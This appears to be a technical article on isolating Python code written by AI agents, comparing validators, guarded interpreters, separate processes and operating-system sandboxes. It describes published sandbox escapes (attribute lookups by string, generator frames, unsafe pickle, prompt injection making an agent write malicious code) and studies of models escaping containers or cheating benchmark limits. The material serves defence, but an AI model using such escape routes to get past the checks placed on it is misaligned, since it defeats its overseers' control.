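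STELP produced the same output as standard Python on all 361 programs tested that used only permitted features. On 262 programs, it added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93 milliseconds to the running time. The mean is higher because of a few slow cases, the worst of which took 520 milliseconds longer. The checks run on every loop iteration, so they slow down a program with many iterations but would hardly affect one that mostly waits for tools.

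Using STELP's written feedback, Llama 3.3 70B repaired 90.2% of the programs within two attempts, while 8% needed more than ten.

### Interpreters with their own objects

The systems above control how the agent's code runs, but the code still handles the host's real Python objects. So the checks have to block every unwanted path from those objects to the rest of the process. An interpreter can avoid this by giving the program its own values instead of the host's objects, and implementing only the operations the program needs.

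*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses such an interpreter. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a subset of Python. A separate model, which can't call any tools, extracts information from untrusted text such as emails. The interpreter runs the program and attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's security policies.

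Suppose the payment function also took a recipient, and an invoice contained instructions to pay a stranger. A static check can't tell where the recipient's name will come from, and an ordinary guard receives only the finished text. CaMeL's interpreter would record that the name came from the invoice, and a policy could refuse payments to recipients the user hadn't named. This protects against a harmful call that breaks no syntax rule and touches no forbidden attribute, but someone has to write the policy.

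Pydantic's Monty goes further in separating the program from the host. It is written in Rust and runs Python code without the standard Python interpreter. The number 40 in a Monty program is a value inside Monty, with no reference to the classes, modules or functions of a host written in Python. A chain that starts at `(40).__class__` therefore can't end at the host's `open`, even if no rule forbids `__class__`. The host's objects are outside the reachable set R, so references to them don't need to be blocked one by one.

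The agent can still affect the host through the functions the host supplies. The host's `pay` would enforce the real limit, as it does when the agent's code runs in Anthropic's container. But if the host also supplies a function `set_limit`, the agent's program can raise the limit despite the separation of objects. A bug in the interpreter could also break the separation. Still, the developer only has to review a small set of functions instead of everything reachable from a Python object.

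Monty's drawback is limited compatibility with existing Python code. Its developers have to implement each Python feature separately, and early releases in 2026 lacked class definitions and had only a few standard modules. Large libraries are harder to support because much of NumPy and pandas is compiled code written for the standard interpreter, which Monty can't load. An agent that would normally calculate monthly totals with one pandas call has to write its own loop, or the host has to provide a function for the job.

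Sharing live data also becomes harder. In the NVIDIA framework from the first section, an agent's variable can refer to a table of several million rows without copying it. With Monty, the host has to convert data into values that the interpreter supports, which takes time and memory for a large table. The host could instead keep the table and offer a function such as `monthly_total(month)`, but then someone has to decide in advance which calculations the agent will need.

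## Why do these checks miss things?

A developer can fix a carelessly written rule, such as one that checks `Assign` statements and omits loops. But some misses would remain however carefully the rules were written, because no checker can correctly predict what every program will do.

### No checker can judge every program correctly

Suppose an agent wrote this program, where `is_sum_of_two_primes` is a short function that does what its name suggests:

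```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
account.limit = 500
```

The last line runs only if the loop stops, and the loop stops only at an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. According to the Goldbach conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, there is no such number. To tell for certain whether this program ever raises the limit, a checker would have to settle the conjecture.

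One difficult program doesn't show that a perfect checker is impossible, but a short argument does:

1. Suppose a checker C always gives an answer, and is always right about whether a program will ever set `account.limit`.
2. Take any program P that only does arithmetic and never touches the account.
3. Add the line `account.limit = 500` to the end of P. The new program sets the limit if P finishes, and never sets it otherwise.
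4. C's answer about the new program therefore also reveals whether P finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question correctly for every program, so C can't exist.

Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The same argument applies to changing a class or reading `__class__`, because only the last line differs.

So any checker that always reaches a verdict must reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. A checker is sound if it never accepts a harmful program. The rule that rejects every attribute node marked `Store` or `Del` is sound for writes that use ordinary attribute syntax. It rejects the program above because of the program's last line, even if that line would never run. Many real validators make both kinds of error. For example, DrugClaw rejects a harmless `lambda`, while its stated rules allow `statistics.median = min`.

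This result matters less in practice than in theory, because it concerns all possible programs, and a checker could still be right about every program that a particular model writes. A time limit also makes the question answerable, because the host could run the program in a disposable copy of its environment until the limit and observe what it does. But that is not a static check, and the real run might receive different data.

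### Checking a smaller language

A developer can make a check sound by having it look for anything in the program that could make the forbidden access. Almost any function call in full Python might do this, but the developer can rule out the access if the language is small enough.

Consider a language for paying bills that has only these expressions:

- a number, such as 40
- a variable to which the program has already assigned a value
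- the sum, difference or product of two expressions
- a call to `max`, `min` or `pay`, with expressions as arguments

Here `pay` is a host function that makes a payment from the account and returns the new balance. A program can assign an expression to a plain variable, use `if` to compare two expressions, and loop over a list of numbers written in the source. The language has no attributes, imports or text.

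Programs in this language can't set `account.limit` themselves, which we can prove by induction on the size of an expression. The smallest expressions are numbers or variables that contain numbers. Larger expressions either add, subtract or multiply smaller ones, or pass them to `max`, `min` or `pay`. If the smaller expressions yield numbers, so does the larger one, unless a call raises an error. So every value in the program is a number. Python numbers have attributes that lead to other objects, but this language has no syntax for reading them. Programs can assign only to plain variables, so any other change must come from `pay`.

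The proof depends on the functions behaving as the developer expects. If `pay` evaluated text as code, or returned the account object, the proof would fail. It also assumes that the host has no way of running a program that skips the check, and that the Python interpreter has no bug that lets simple arithmetic corrupt its memory. The proof doesn't show that the payments are sensible, so a program could still pay the same bill twice.

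Adding a `while` loop would leave the proof intact, even though nobody could then predict in general whether a program would finish. Allowing attribute reads affects the proof much more. The small validator from the third section permits reads of nearly any attribute that doesn't start with two underscores, so an accepted program can reach any object those reads lead to. The developer then has to examine all of those objects and their methods, which is manageable for an account and a few numbers but probably hopeless for pandas.

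Published flaws show how these assumptions fail. A CVE number identifies one publicly reported flaw, and most CVE entries have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The flaws discussed here have five main causes, and some flaws have more than one.

### The source doesn't show the name

PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, searched the syntax tree of agent code for dangerous attribute names, such as those that lead from a class to its base classes. According to *CVE-2026-40158* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the filter inspected only attribute nodes, so code could evade it by passing a forbidden name as a string to a built-in method that looks up attributes.

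OSV's *CVE-2026-40158* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the problem 8.6, or High. PraisonAI's developers fixed it in version 4.5.128.

PraisonAI's filter blocked particular dangerous names, but not the lookup method used in this attack. A ban on all dunder names in attribute nodes works better here, because the lookup method has a dunder name. Searching strings for forbidden names would have caught only the simplest form of the attack.

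### Trusted code makes the access

In other cases, the forbidden read happens inside the interpreter rather than in the agent's code. RestrictedPython's guards originally missed the attribute reads that `format` makes this way. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-41039* (2023), anyone who controlled a format string could read every object reachable through a chain of attributes or items from one they already had.

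The flaw affected all versions known at the time. The maintainers fixed it in versions 5.4 and 6.2, but users who couldn't upgrade had no workaround.

OSV's *CVE-2023-41039* (2023) scores the vulnerability at 8.3, while *CVE-2023-41039* on cve.yack.one, which collects such entries, reports NVD's score as 7.7. The higher score also counts an attacker's ability to change data, while the lower one counts only the loss of confidentiality. The description mentions only reading, so 7.7 fits better, although an attacker could do more with a password read this way.

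To solve this problem, a host has to identify which trusted functions look up attributes for the caller. Checking the agent's code more thoroughly won't help, because a call to such a function, like `format`, looks harmless and is often harmless.

### A permitted module leads to a forbidden one

Agenta is an open-source platform for building applications on language models. Its users could write Python code to evaluate results, and the server ran that code in its own process under RestrictedPython. The developers had put NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, on the list of permitted packages. *CVE-2026-27952* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that NumPy exposes one of Python's inspection modules as an ordinary attribute, through which a logged-in user could reach functions that run system commands.

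RestrictedPython's rule against names with leading underscores didn't help because no name on this path had one. A guard like django-moo's, which covers reads that lead from one module to another, probably would have helped. The mistake was more in Agenta's policy than in the library.

The flaw affected Agenta's server before version 0.48.1, but not the separate Python library that developers install on their own machines. Agenta first removed NumPy from the list, then in version 0.60 replaced RestrictedPython with a different way of running the code. INCIBE gives the flaw a score of 8.8, while *CVE-2026-27952* (2026), from the security company Tenable, gives it 9.9. Tenable assumes that the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, and under the scoring formula that assumption alone would account for the difference.

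smolagents had a similar problem. Attackers could misuse the modules and functions that its local interpreter permitted to run any code they liked on the host, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026). The interpreter had both static and runtime checks at the time. Hugging Face fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-5120, in version 1.17.0.

Public databases differ more on this flaw than on any of the others so far. OSV's entry gives a score of 9.9 and lists every version before 1.17.0 as affected. A second OSV entry, *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), gives 7.6 and lists only version 1.14.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives 10.0. The two OSV scores differ only in their assumptions about whether a user has to do something for the attack to work and whether the damage can spread. For an agent that reads web pages unattended, the higher score seems more realistic. The difference in affected versions matters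 more in practice, because someone on version 1.10 who saw only the narrower list would wrongly think they were safe.

A permitted module can also be dangerous in itself. *smolagents@1.26.0*, a page about that release by the security company Snyk, describes a case involving an authorised module for web requests. Agent code can use the module to contact addresses inside the host's own network, which outsiders normally can't reach. Snyk lists no fixed version. A rule about Python syntax probably couldn't prevent this, since the program uses the module as intended. The host would have to filter the requests.

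### A second path lacks the check

A rule protects the host only if it covers every route to the forbidden operation. PraisonAI could run agent code directly, where it blocked more than 30 attribute names, or in a subprocess, the default, where it blocked only 11. Tenable's *CVE-2026-39888* explains that the shorter list lacked the names that code can use to get from a caught error to Python's real built-in functions.

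OSV's *PYSEC-2026-486* (2026) scores this flaw at 9.9. The developers fixed it in version 1.5.115 of `praisonaiagents`, a separately versioned package. They could have avoided the mismatch by using one list for both routes. Anyone comparing the two modes would have had good reason to trust the weaker one, since its setting was called "sandbox" and it used a separate process.

A language feature can also provide the second path. RestrictedPython blocked names with leading underscores, which closes off most of Python's internals, but code could still reach some through generator attributes such as `gi_frame`. NVD's *CVE-2023-37271* reports that code could use these attributes to escape the restricted program and potentially run anything in the interpreter.

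The maintainers fixed this in versions 5.3 and 6.1. NVD's entry has no severity score. According to NVD, Zope and Plone, two web systems built on RestrictedPython, were at risk only on sites that let untrusted users edit scripts or templates, a setup it considers extremely rare. A code agent that follows text from strangers is much like those untrusted users, so this setup would be normal for an agent.

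smolagents also had a flaw in its rule on dunder names. In NVD's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), the description is brief: the interpreter didn't check these attributes completely, so an attacker who used prompt injection to make the agent write malicious code could escape. GCVE's *CVE-2025-9959* gives a score of 7.6, and OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* lists version 1.21.0 as the first with the repair.

NVD's *CVE-2026-4963*, published in March 2026, describes a code injection flaw in a development version of smolagents 1.25.0 and attributes it to an incomplete fix of the earlier flaw. The entry lists three interpreter functions, which handle statements such as `+=`, function calls and `with` blocks. An interpreter of this kind has separate code for each type of syntax, so a check that developers add for one type doesn't automatically apply to the others.

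### Has Hugging Face fixed CVE-2026-4963?

No published entry lists a fixed version, and the flaw is probably still open in version 1.26.0.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), in a copy from 21 May 2026, lists no solution and gives the affected versions as all those up to 1.25.0-dev.0. The finished version 1.25.0 had come out on 14 May (Roucher, 2026, *smolagents 1.25.0*). GitLab's range therefore ends just before the release that people install, probably because the person who reported the flaw had tested a development version, so it isn't evidence of a fix. But a tool that relies on that range to scan a project for known flaws would not flag 1.25.0.

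Snyk's page on 1.26.0, however, lists a code injection flaw in the same interpreter. The flaw involves agent-defined classes whose own methods run when an object is converted to text. It affects version 1.21.0 and all later versions, and there is no fix. Snyk doesn't give a CVE number, but this may well be CVE-2026-4963 under another description, because the affected range begins with the version that was supposed to fix CVE-2025-9959.

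Hugging Face may never publish a complete fix, since it no longer promises that the local interpreter in *smolagents* provides protection. According to NVD's entry, the company did not respond to the report. In the package description for version 1.26.0, the maintainers write that the interpreter "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary". The 1.25.0 description already contained this warning, but that version's technical reference did not.

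The severity scores for this flaw are so far apart that they are of little use without the assumptions behind them. NVD's entry quotes a score from VulDB, a private vulnerability database. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) gives three scores, one for each version of the scoring system, and so does Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), which Tenable updated on 26 October:

| Source | CVSS version 2 | CVSS version 3 | CVSS version 4 |
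|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB, as quoted by NVD | – | – | 5.3 |
| GitLab | – | 6.3 | – |
| INCIBE | 7.5 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Tenable | 7.5 | 10 | 5.3 |

The disagreement is clearest in the version 3 scores. GitLab gave 6.3, assuming that a user has to take part, that the damage stays within the component, and that it is limited. Tenable gave 10, assuming the opposite on all three points. If an attacker can run code in a host that holds passwords and payment functions, the damage isn't limited, so 10 is probably closer for the hosts that matter most. For someone who runs the agent on their own data in an empty container, even 6.3 may be too high.

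Tenable also publishes estimates from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which forecasts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The estimates are about 0.6% for CVE-2026-4963 and 0.07% for the Agenta flaw. CVSS scores measure how bad a successful attack would be, so a flaw can score 10 and still be very unlikely to be attacked. But the forecasts are averages over all kinds of users, and someone who runs a public agent with access to money is likely to face a higher risk.

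### The interpreter has a bug

The remaining cause is in the Python interpreter, outside both the checker and the host's policy. RestrictedPython permitted `try` statements with `except*`, which handles groups of errors. GitLab's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) reports that a bug in the standard interpreter could make it treat an object of one type as another when running such a statement, which could allow code to bypass the restrictions.

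The flaw affected RestrictedPython from version 6.0 until version 8.0, when the maintainers removed support for `except*` because they couldn't fix the interpreter themselves. GitLab scores the flaw's severity at 7.9. Python's developers had already fixed the bug in some versions of Python.

No rule about names or attributes could have prevented this, because the program didn't need to use a forbidden name. The proof for the bill-paying language would have failed in the same way if the bug had been in the interpreter's code for addition. But a small language does reduce this risk, because each feature that a validator permits exposes the interpreter code behind it. The small validator from the third section doesn't permit `try`, so it would have rejected the program even if nobody knew about the bug.

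### Why repairs differ in how long they last

A developer who adds a name to a denylist removes one reference from the graph behind the reachable set in the second section. This blocks every path that uses that reference but leaves all other paths open. For example, in May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026) described a new escape in PraisonAI that worked despite the patches for CVE-2026-39888, CVE-2026-40158 and a third flaw. A permitted built-in function had a reference back to the module that contained all the other built-in functions.

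Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47392*, from another security company, gives a score of 9.9 and lists PraisonAI 4.6.40 and `praisonaiagents` 1.6.40 as the fixed versions. This fix may hold, but the same function has had four flaws, so relying on it would be unwise.

Removing a starting point is more reliable because it removes every path from that point, unless another object leads to the same place. Agenta did this when it removed NumPy, but users lost a library that evaluation code often needs, which may be part of why the developers later replaced the whole arrangement. RestrictedPython's removal of `except*` was much less disruptive because few programs use it.

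A list of published flaws can't show how common such problems are. Researchers look harder at popular packages, and a validator may have no CVE only because no one has tried to attack it.

### Why Stinner gave up on pysandbox

Python's developers were arguing about these problems long before code agents existed. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (November 2013), Stinner told them that he was abandoning pysandbox after three years of work. It ran untrusted code inside the standard interpreter and blocked the features that the code could use to escape. Other developers had warned him that the design was unsafe, but he wrote that he had needed to find out for himself.

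He describes a history much like PraisonAI's. He released version 1.0 in June 2010. Three months later, someone escaped by altering the dictionary that holds Python's built-in functions. He blocked several ordinary dictionary operations, but another way to alter the dictionary turned up just afterwards. Seven months later there were more vulnerabilities. He also had to remove the time limit because it didn't work on long calculations in C code.

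In the autumn of 2013, a security challenge produced two more escapes in less than a day. One used error messages from `compile` to read lines of files on the disk. The other used a traceback to reach the host's variables.

Stinner fixed both flaws, but he considered the `compile` flaw proof that a sandbox inside the standard interpreter can't work. He had blocked `open`, but an unrelated function still gave access to the disk. He argued that a security product should have as little code as possible to review, while pysandbox depended on all of Python's core. Two of the core's directories contained more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug could be enough to escape the sandbox.

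"Proof" is too strong a word for one flaw that he fixed. The size of the interpreter is the better argument, and the 2025 `except*` bug supports it.

His other reason was that pysandbox had become nearly unusable. Programs couldn't delete an item from a dictionary, and the host couldn't pass them arbitrary objects. Users couldn't switch off individual protections either, because the sandbox's security depended on all of them. He wrote that it was of no practical use for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. He had begun to move the untrusted code into a subprocess, which made it easier to limit time and memory, but the host then had to serialize every object it sent. He advised putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox.

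### The case for a restricted subset

Glenn Linderman, quoted in Coghlan's (2013) reply in *The pysandbox project is broken*, asked whether the problem lay in the Python language or only in the standard interpreter, in which case a different interpreter might help. He thought a restricted subset of Python with a validating compiler could still be a useful language, even if run-time checks made it slower.

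Christian Heimes, a Python core developer, agreed that a limited, well-defined subset might work, and pointed to Zope's long experience with restricted Python. He also wanted any such project to start with a clear account of the threats and goals. For example, if the untrusted code doesn't need `compile`, removing that function also removes the flaw that convinced Stinner. Heimes also noted that the standard interpreter still had bugs that let ordinary code crash it, and that someone would have to fix these first.

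Coghlan himself was less hopeful, replying that the standard advice had long been to use a subprocess and the operating system's own sandboxing. A few days later he acknowledged that this approach isn't portable, meaning it works differently on each operating system. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, answered half-jokingly that he didn't believe in portable security, and praised Stinner for publishing a negative result.

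Tismer (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, nearly used pysandbox in production before he saw its flaws. He asked whether everyone really needed full isolation or whether a compromise would serve 98% of common needs, and he suggested sorting out what people expected from a "secure Python" before building another one. The disagreement in the thread comes mostly from differences in those expectations. Stinner wanted to run nearly arbitrary Python from people who were trying to break out, while Linderman and Heimes had a smaller language in mind. Stinner's conclusion has held up well for his purpose.

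Events since then have partly supported both sides. RestrictedPython is still in use, and its maintainers still find holes in it. Pydantic's Monty is close to what Linderman proposed. Stinner's complaint about usability may also matter less for code agents than it did for human programmers. If a model can't delete an item from a dictionary, it can usually write the line differently, whereas a person would probably look for another tool.

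## What does isolation by the operating system stop that a validator cannot?

Stinner and Coghlan both recommended leaving isolation to the operating system. Its core, the kernel, controls access to the disk, the network and other processes, and a program can use these only through requests called system calls. On Linux, a program calls `openat` to open a file, `execve` to run another program and `connect` to contact a server.

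The kernel receives only the system call, whatever Python expression caused it. These three lines have different syntax trees:

```python
open("/home/ana/passwords.csv")
f = open; f("/home/ana/passwords.csv")
pd.read_csv("/home/ana/passwords.csv")
```

A validator has to recognise each form, but all three lead to an `openat` call with the same path. If the kernel blocks access to files in that folder, it does so whether the code reached `open` through `__class__`, a generator's frame or a route that nobody has published yet. The escapes in the last section went through very different Python objects, but an attacker would still have needed the same few system calls to read a file or run a command.

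The Linux kernel has a few hundred documented entry points, which its developers have long treated as a security boundary, while Python's developers never designed its objects as one. This difference weakens the objection to operating-system isolation, based on Stinner's argument about code size, that the kernel is far larger than the Python interpreter.

### What each mechanism limits

Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. In a new process namespace, code can't list or signal the host's other processes. In a new network namespace, it has no connection to the outside until someone sets one up. A container is mostly a process with its own namespaces, a filter on system calls, and caps on memory and processor time. All containers on a machine still use the same kernel.

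Seccomp is the usual filter on system calls. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that the filter receives the call's number and arguments but can't follow pointers. The path in an `openat` call is text in the process's memory, and the argument gives only its address. A filter can therefore forbid `openat` altogether but can't allow it for only one folder. Filters can't read the path because another thread might change it after the check and before the kernel used it. The documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", and describes seccomp as a way to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach.

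Landlock fills some of that gap. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes how a process can use it to restrict itself without administrator rights, for example to reading one folder and writing to another. Child processes inherit the restrictions, and nobody can remove them afterwards. Landlock also has network rules, but these specify a port, not a server, so a rule that allows port 443 allows connections to nearly every website. It still cannot block some actions, such as changing a file's permissions or reading its size and dates.

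The kernel's version also limits what Landlock can restrict. Rules for TCP, which carries most web traffic, came several versions before those for UDP, which carries most domain name lookups. On a kernel with only the TCP rules, code could send data out over UDP. Salaün recommends that applications apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and run without the rest. That is sensible for a text editor that uses Landlock as extra protection, but a host that runs code from an agent should not start if a restriction it needs is missing.

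gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the real one. It handles the code's system calls itself, so an attacker has to find a flaw in gVisor before attacking the kernel underneath. A small virtual machine, such as those that Amazon's Firecracker creates, gives the code a complete kernel of its own. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. What remains shared is the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and either can have flaws too.

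### How Sandlock divides the work

Starting a container or virtual machine for every snippet is slow if an agent runs dozens a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool for developers' own computers that uses Landlock and seccomp without containers or administrator rights. The kernel enforces rules whose outcome is known before the code starts, and a supervisor in the parent process handles rules that depend on run-time values.

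Suppose the agent's code may contact only one server:

1. Before the code starts, Sandlock looks up the server's address and saves it, so that a later change to the domain name's records can't redirect the connection.
2. The code calls `connect`. The seccomp filter holds the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the destination from the code's memory and compares its copy with the saved address.
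4. If they match, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address. If not, it returns an error.

In the last step, the supervisor uses the copy because another thread could have changed the original after the check. For much the same reason, a host compiles the tree it has validated rather than the source text.

The supervisor can also show the host the name and arguments of each program the code starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on this, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. A list of forbidden program names is therefore about as weak as a list of forbidden Python names. Wang and Zheng suggest using the name only as a signal. For example, the host could cut off network access once an agent has finished installing packages and starts to run tests.

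On the developers' workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a small command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. Redis, a database, handled 75,200 writes per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76% of the unrestricted rate. However, Sandlock was slower for network messages that go through the supervisor. A round trip took 55 microseconds, compared with 20 without a sandbox and 19 in Docker. This delay is negligible for an agent, since a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

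The paper also lists start times of about 30 milliseconds for firejail and bubblewrap (both based on namespaces), 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor. It describes experiments only for Sandlock and Docker, so these figures are best read as rough estimates. Even so, avoiding a delay of 5 milliseconds is a poor reason to run an agent's code inside the host, since starting Python and importing pandas will usually take longer.

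There is less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders, and Sandlock did what the policy required each time. This shows that the rules work when code breaks them openly, but nobody tried to get around them. Sandlock limits memory by counting how much the code requests through certain system calls, which Wang and Zheng consider adequate for buggy programs but not for hostile ones. They do not claim that Sandlock protects against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine for services that run code from many untrusted customers.

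### What the kernel can't protect

When Python runs `account.limit = 500`, it writes to memory that the process already owns. This usually takes no system call, so there is nothing for seccomp or Landlock to block.

Running the agent's code in its own restricted thread doesn't protect the host program. Landlock can apply rules to one thread, but all threads in a process share memory, and Salaün notes that threads "are not security boundaries". The agent's code could replace `Account.pay` with its own function, and an unrestricted thread that later called `pay` would run that function with the host's full permissions.

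The host could instead restrict itself as a whole after it starts, which Sandlock supports. This would make an escape much less damaging, since the code couldn't read files outside the permitted folders. But the host would lose the same access, and files it had already opened would remain usable. If one of them is the customer database, agent code that reaches the open file object could still use it.

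*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether language models can analyse and edit the weights of a neural network. The tasks limit how often an agent may run the network, because otherwise it could find a good edit by trial and error. An OS-level sandbox built with bubblewrap confines each agent to its working folder and the task's files, and allows connections only to its own model and a local service that supplies the weights. But the kernel can't enforce the limit on running the network, because running and analysing a network both consist mostly of multiplying matrices in the process's own memory. A cap on processor time wouldn't distinguish them either, since some permitted analyses need more arithmetic than a run does.

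The benchmark therefore adds a guard inside Python. The guard wraps each array of weights in an object that records the calculations on it, and it flags sequences typical of running a network. The sandbox and the guard work independently. To test them, Marasini and colleagues wrote 29 scripted cheats and 30 honest programs and ran each three times. The audit, which uses the guard's records along with transcripts and network logs, flagged 28 of the cheats every time and none of the honest programs. The sandbox blocked the one cheat that the audit missed.

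Results with real agents are harder to interpret. The audit quarantined 39 of the 312 benchmark runs by five models, and nobody has yet reviewed those 39. Some may be false alarms, which scripted tests with known answers are unlikely to reveal.

### The account in one process, the agent's code in another

Now suppose the host keeps the real account and starts a worker, a second process that runs the agent's code. The two processes have separate memory, so the host can't hand over `account` itself. It sends the text `{"balance": 2000, "limit": 100}`, and the worker builds its own object from it:

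```python
# in the worker
account = Account(**json.loads(message))
account.limit = 500
account.pay(300)      # this copy's balance falls to 1700
```

Python raises no error, but the host's account still has a balance of 2000 and a limit of 100. Changing a class doesn't affect the host either, because `Account.pay = other_function` changes only the worker's class.

To make a real payment, the agent's code has to send a request, such as `{"action": "pay", "amount": 40}`. The host handles it like this:

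```python
# in the host
def handle(line):
    request = json.loads(line)
    if type(request) is not dict or set(request) != {"action", "amount"}:
        raise ValueError("unknown request")
    if request["action"] != "pay":
        raise ValueError("unknown action")
    if type(request["amount"]) is not int or request["amount"] <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be a positive whole number")
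    account.pay(request["amount"])
    return json.dumps({"balance": account.balance})
```

Here `account` is the real object. A request for 300 fails in `pay`, and the worker cannot change the limit that `pay` uses.

By default, a separate process is only partly isolated from its host. On Linux, a host can create a worker with `fork`, which copies the host's memory, including any passwords in it. Starting a fresh Python interpreter avoids this, provided the host doesn't pass on its environment variables. If both processes run under the same user account, the worker may also be able to read the host's memory through `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use. Landlock blocks this if it restricts the worker but not the host. Without kernel limits, the worker can still open every file that the user can, and perhaps edit the host's source code.

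### Checks on the messages

Because the code cannot reach the account directly, the obvious way to attack it is through the requests. The function `handle` checks the amount because `pay` only tests whether it is above the limit. Without this check, a request for -1000 would pass that test and add 1000 to the balance. Python's `json` module also accepts `NaN` ("not a number"). Python considers `NaN > 100` false, so `pay` would accept that amount too, and the balance would become `NaN`.

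An agent could still empty the account by making twenty requests for 100 each, all within the per-request limit, so the host should probably cap the daily total as well. It should also cap the length of each message, or the worker could fill the host's memory with one endless line.

The protection disappears if the host accepts the worker's version of the account. Suppose the worker returns `{"balance": 1700, "limit": 500}`. If the host copied both fields into the real account, the assignment to `limit` would take effect. It's safer for the host to accept requests for named actions and work out the new state itself, although the developer then has to define each permitted change, which can be a lot of work when the agent's code is supposed to update a large object.

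A check on an agent's actions needs to cover their arguments as well as their names. E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes, documents a set of tools for agents built with the framework Agno. The developer can list which tools the agent may call, but the list doesn't restrict the arguments. One tool, `upload_file`, copies a file from any path on the machine running the agent framework into the sandbox. If the developer permits this tool without further checks, an agent could copy a private key into the sandbox, where the agent's code can read it, even if the sandbox is working correctly.

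### Why the data format matters

JSON can represent only text, numbers, `true`, `false`, `null`, lists, and dictionaries with text keys. Reading it produces plain values and runs no code from the message. Python's own format, pickle, can store nearly any Python object, which makes it convenient for tables and custom classes. But a pickle is a set of instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include function calls. Whoever writes the pickle can therefore run code in the process that loads it.

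Unsafe deserialization undermined the remote executors in smolagents, which run an agent's code in a Docker container or on a hosted service such as E2B, Modal or Blaxel. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) reports that an attacker could use unvalidated pickle data to run code with the permissions of the service account. So hostile code might not have to break out of its container, because it could return a pickle that runs harmful code when the software outside loads it.

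The advisory appeared on 18 December 2025, before there was a fix. According to Aikido's *smolagents is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), version 1.25.0 fixed the flaw in May 2026. The new version marks each message as safe data or pickle, rejects old messages without a mark, and refuses pickle by default. For nearly five months after the advisory, developers who had followed the advice to use a remote executor remained exposed to the flaw.

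Hugging Face still offers the setting `allow_pickle=True`, which tries JSON first and uses pickle for objects that JSON can't represent safely. The documentation advises using it only with a fully trusted execution environment. This rules out most cases where a developer wants a remote executor for security, because the environment contains code that the developer doesn't trust. It is much more dangerous for the host to load a pickle from the worker than for the worker to load one from the host.

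Refusing pickle makes some work less convenient. With Python's standard `json` module, a tuple comes back as a list, the dictionary key `1` comes back as the text `"1"`, and a date or a pandas table causes an error unless the developer converts it first. The worker could return a table as a list of rows, and the host could check each column's type while rebuilding the table.

### Which measure stops which threat

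The table shows what each measure does on its own. The separate process has the same permissions as the host and exchanges only plain data with it. In the last column, the host and the agent's code share one process, and the developer has restricted all of it.

| Threat | Validator | Guards | Separate process | OS-level isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `account.limit = 500` | Rejects it, if it has such a rule | Refuse it | Changes only a copy | No effect |
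| The same change through another name or a computed field name | Misses it unless the rules are broad | Refuse it, if the write goes through a guard | Changes only a copy | No effect |
| Replacing a method on a class or a function in a module | Same as above | Same as above | Affects only the worker | No effect |
| Reading passwords in the host's memory | Blocks known paths | Block known paths | Stops it, if the worker starts with fresh memory and can't debug the host | Can only limit where the code sends them |
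| Opening private files or starting programs | Blocks known paths | Block known paths | No effect | Stops it, except for permitted folders and programs |
| Contacting a forbidden server | Blocks known modules | Can check the address in guarded calls | No effect | Stops it, if the rules cover servers and all types of traffic |
| Endless loops or heavy memory use | Catches obvious cases | Can count steps, but not inside a library call | The host can stop the worker | Caps the use, but may stop the host too |
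| Paying a stranger an amount within the limit | No effect | No effect, unless they track where the data came from | The host can check the request | No effect |

The methods in the last two columns complement each other. A developer who expects attackers should normally run the agent's code in a worker and apply the operating system's limits to the worker but not to the host.

### How isolation fails

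The best-known weakness of containers is that they share the host's kernel. Namespaces, seccomp and Landlock are parts of that kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can defeat all three at once. User namespaces also let a process reach more of the kernel. A process can create one without special rights and then has all of an administrator's powers inside it. Those powers don't extend to the host, but they let the process call kernel code that ordinary programs can't, and that code may have flaws. Tools that set up sandboxes without administrator rights often rely on user namespaces. The newest version of Landlock can restrict both the creation of namespaces and the use of these powers. Salaün advises restricting them together, because restricting only one leaves a gap.

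Code can escape a misconfigured container without a kernel flaw. A developer may have let the container write to a folder on the host, run it with full privileges, or given it access to the socket that controls Docker. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that language models could identify and exploit weaknesses that the researchers had added to containers. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that all the successful escapes relied on known misconfigurations or published flaws.

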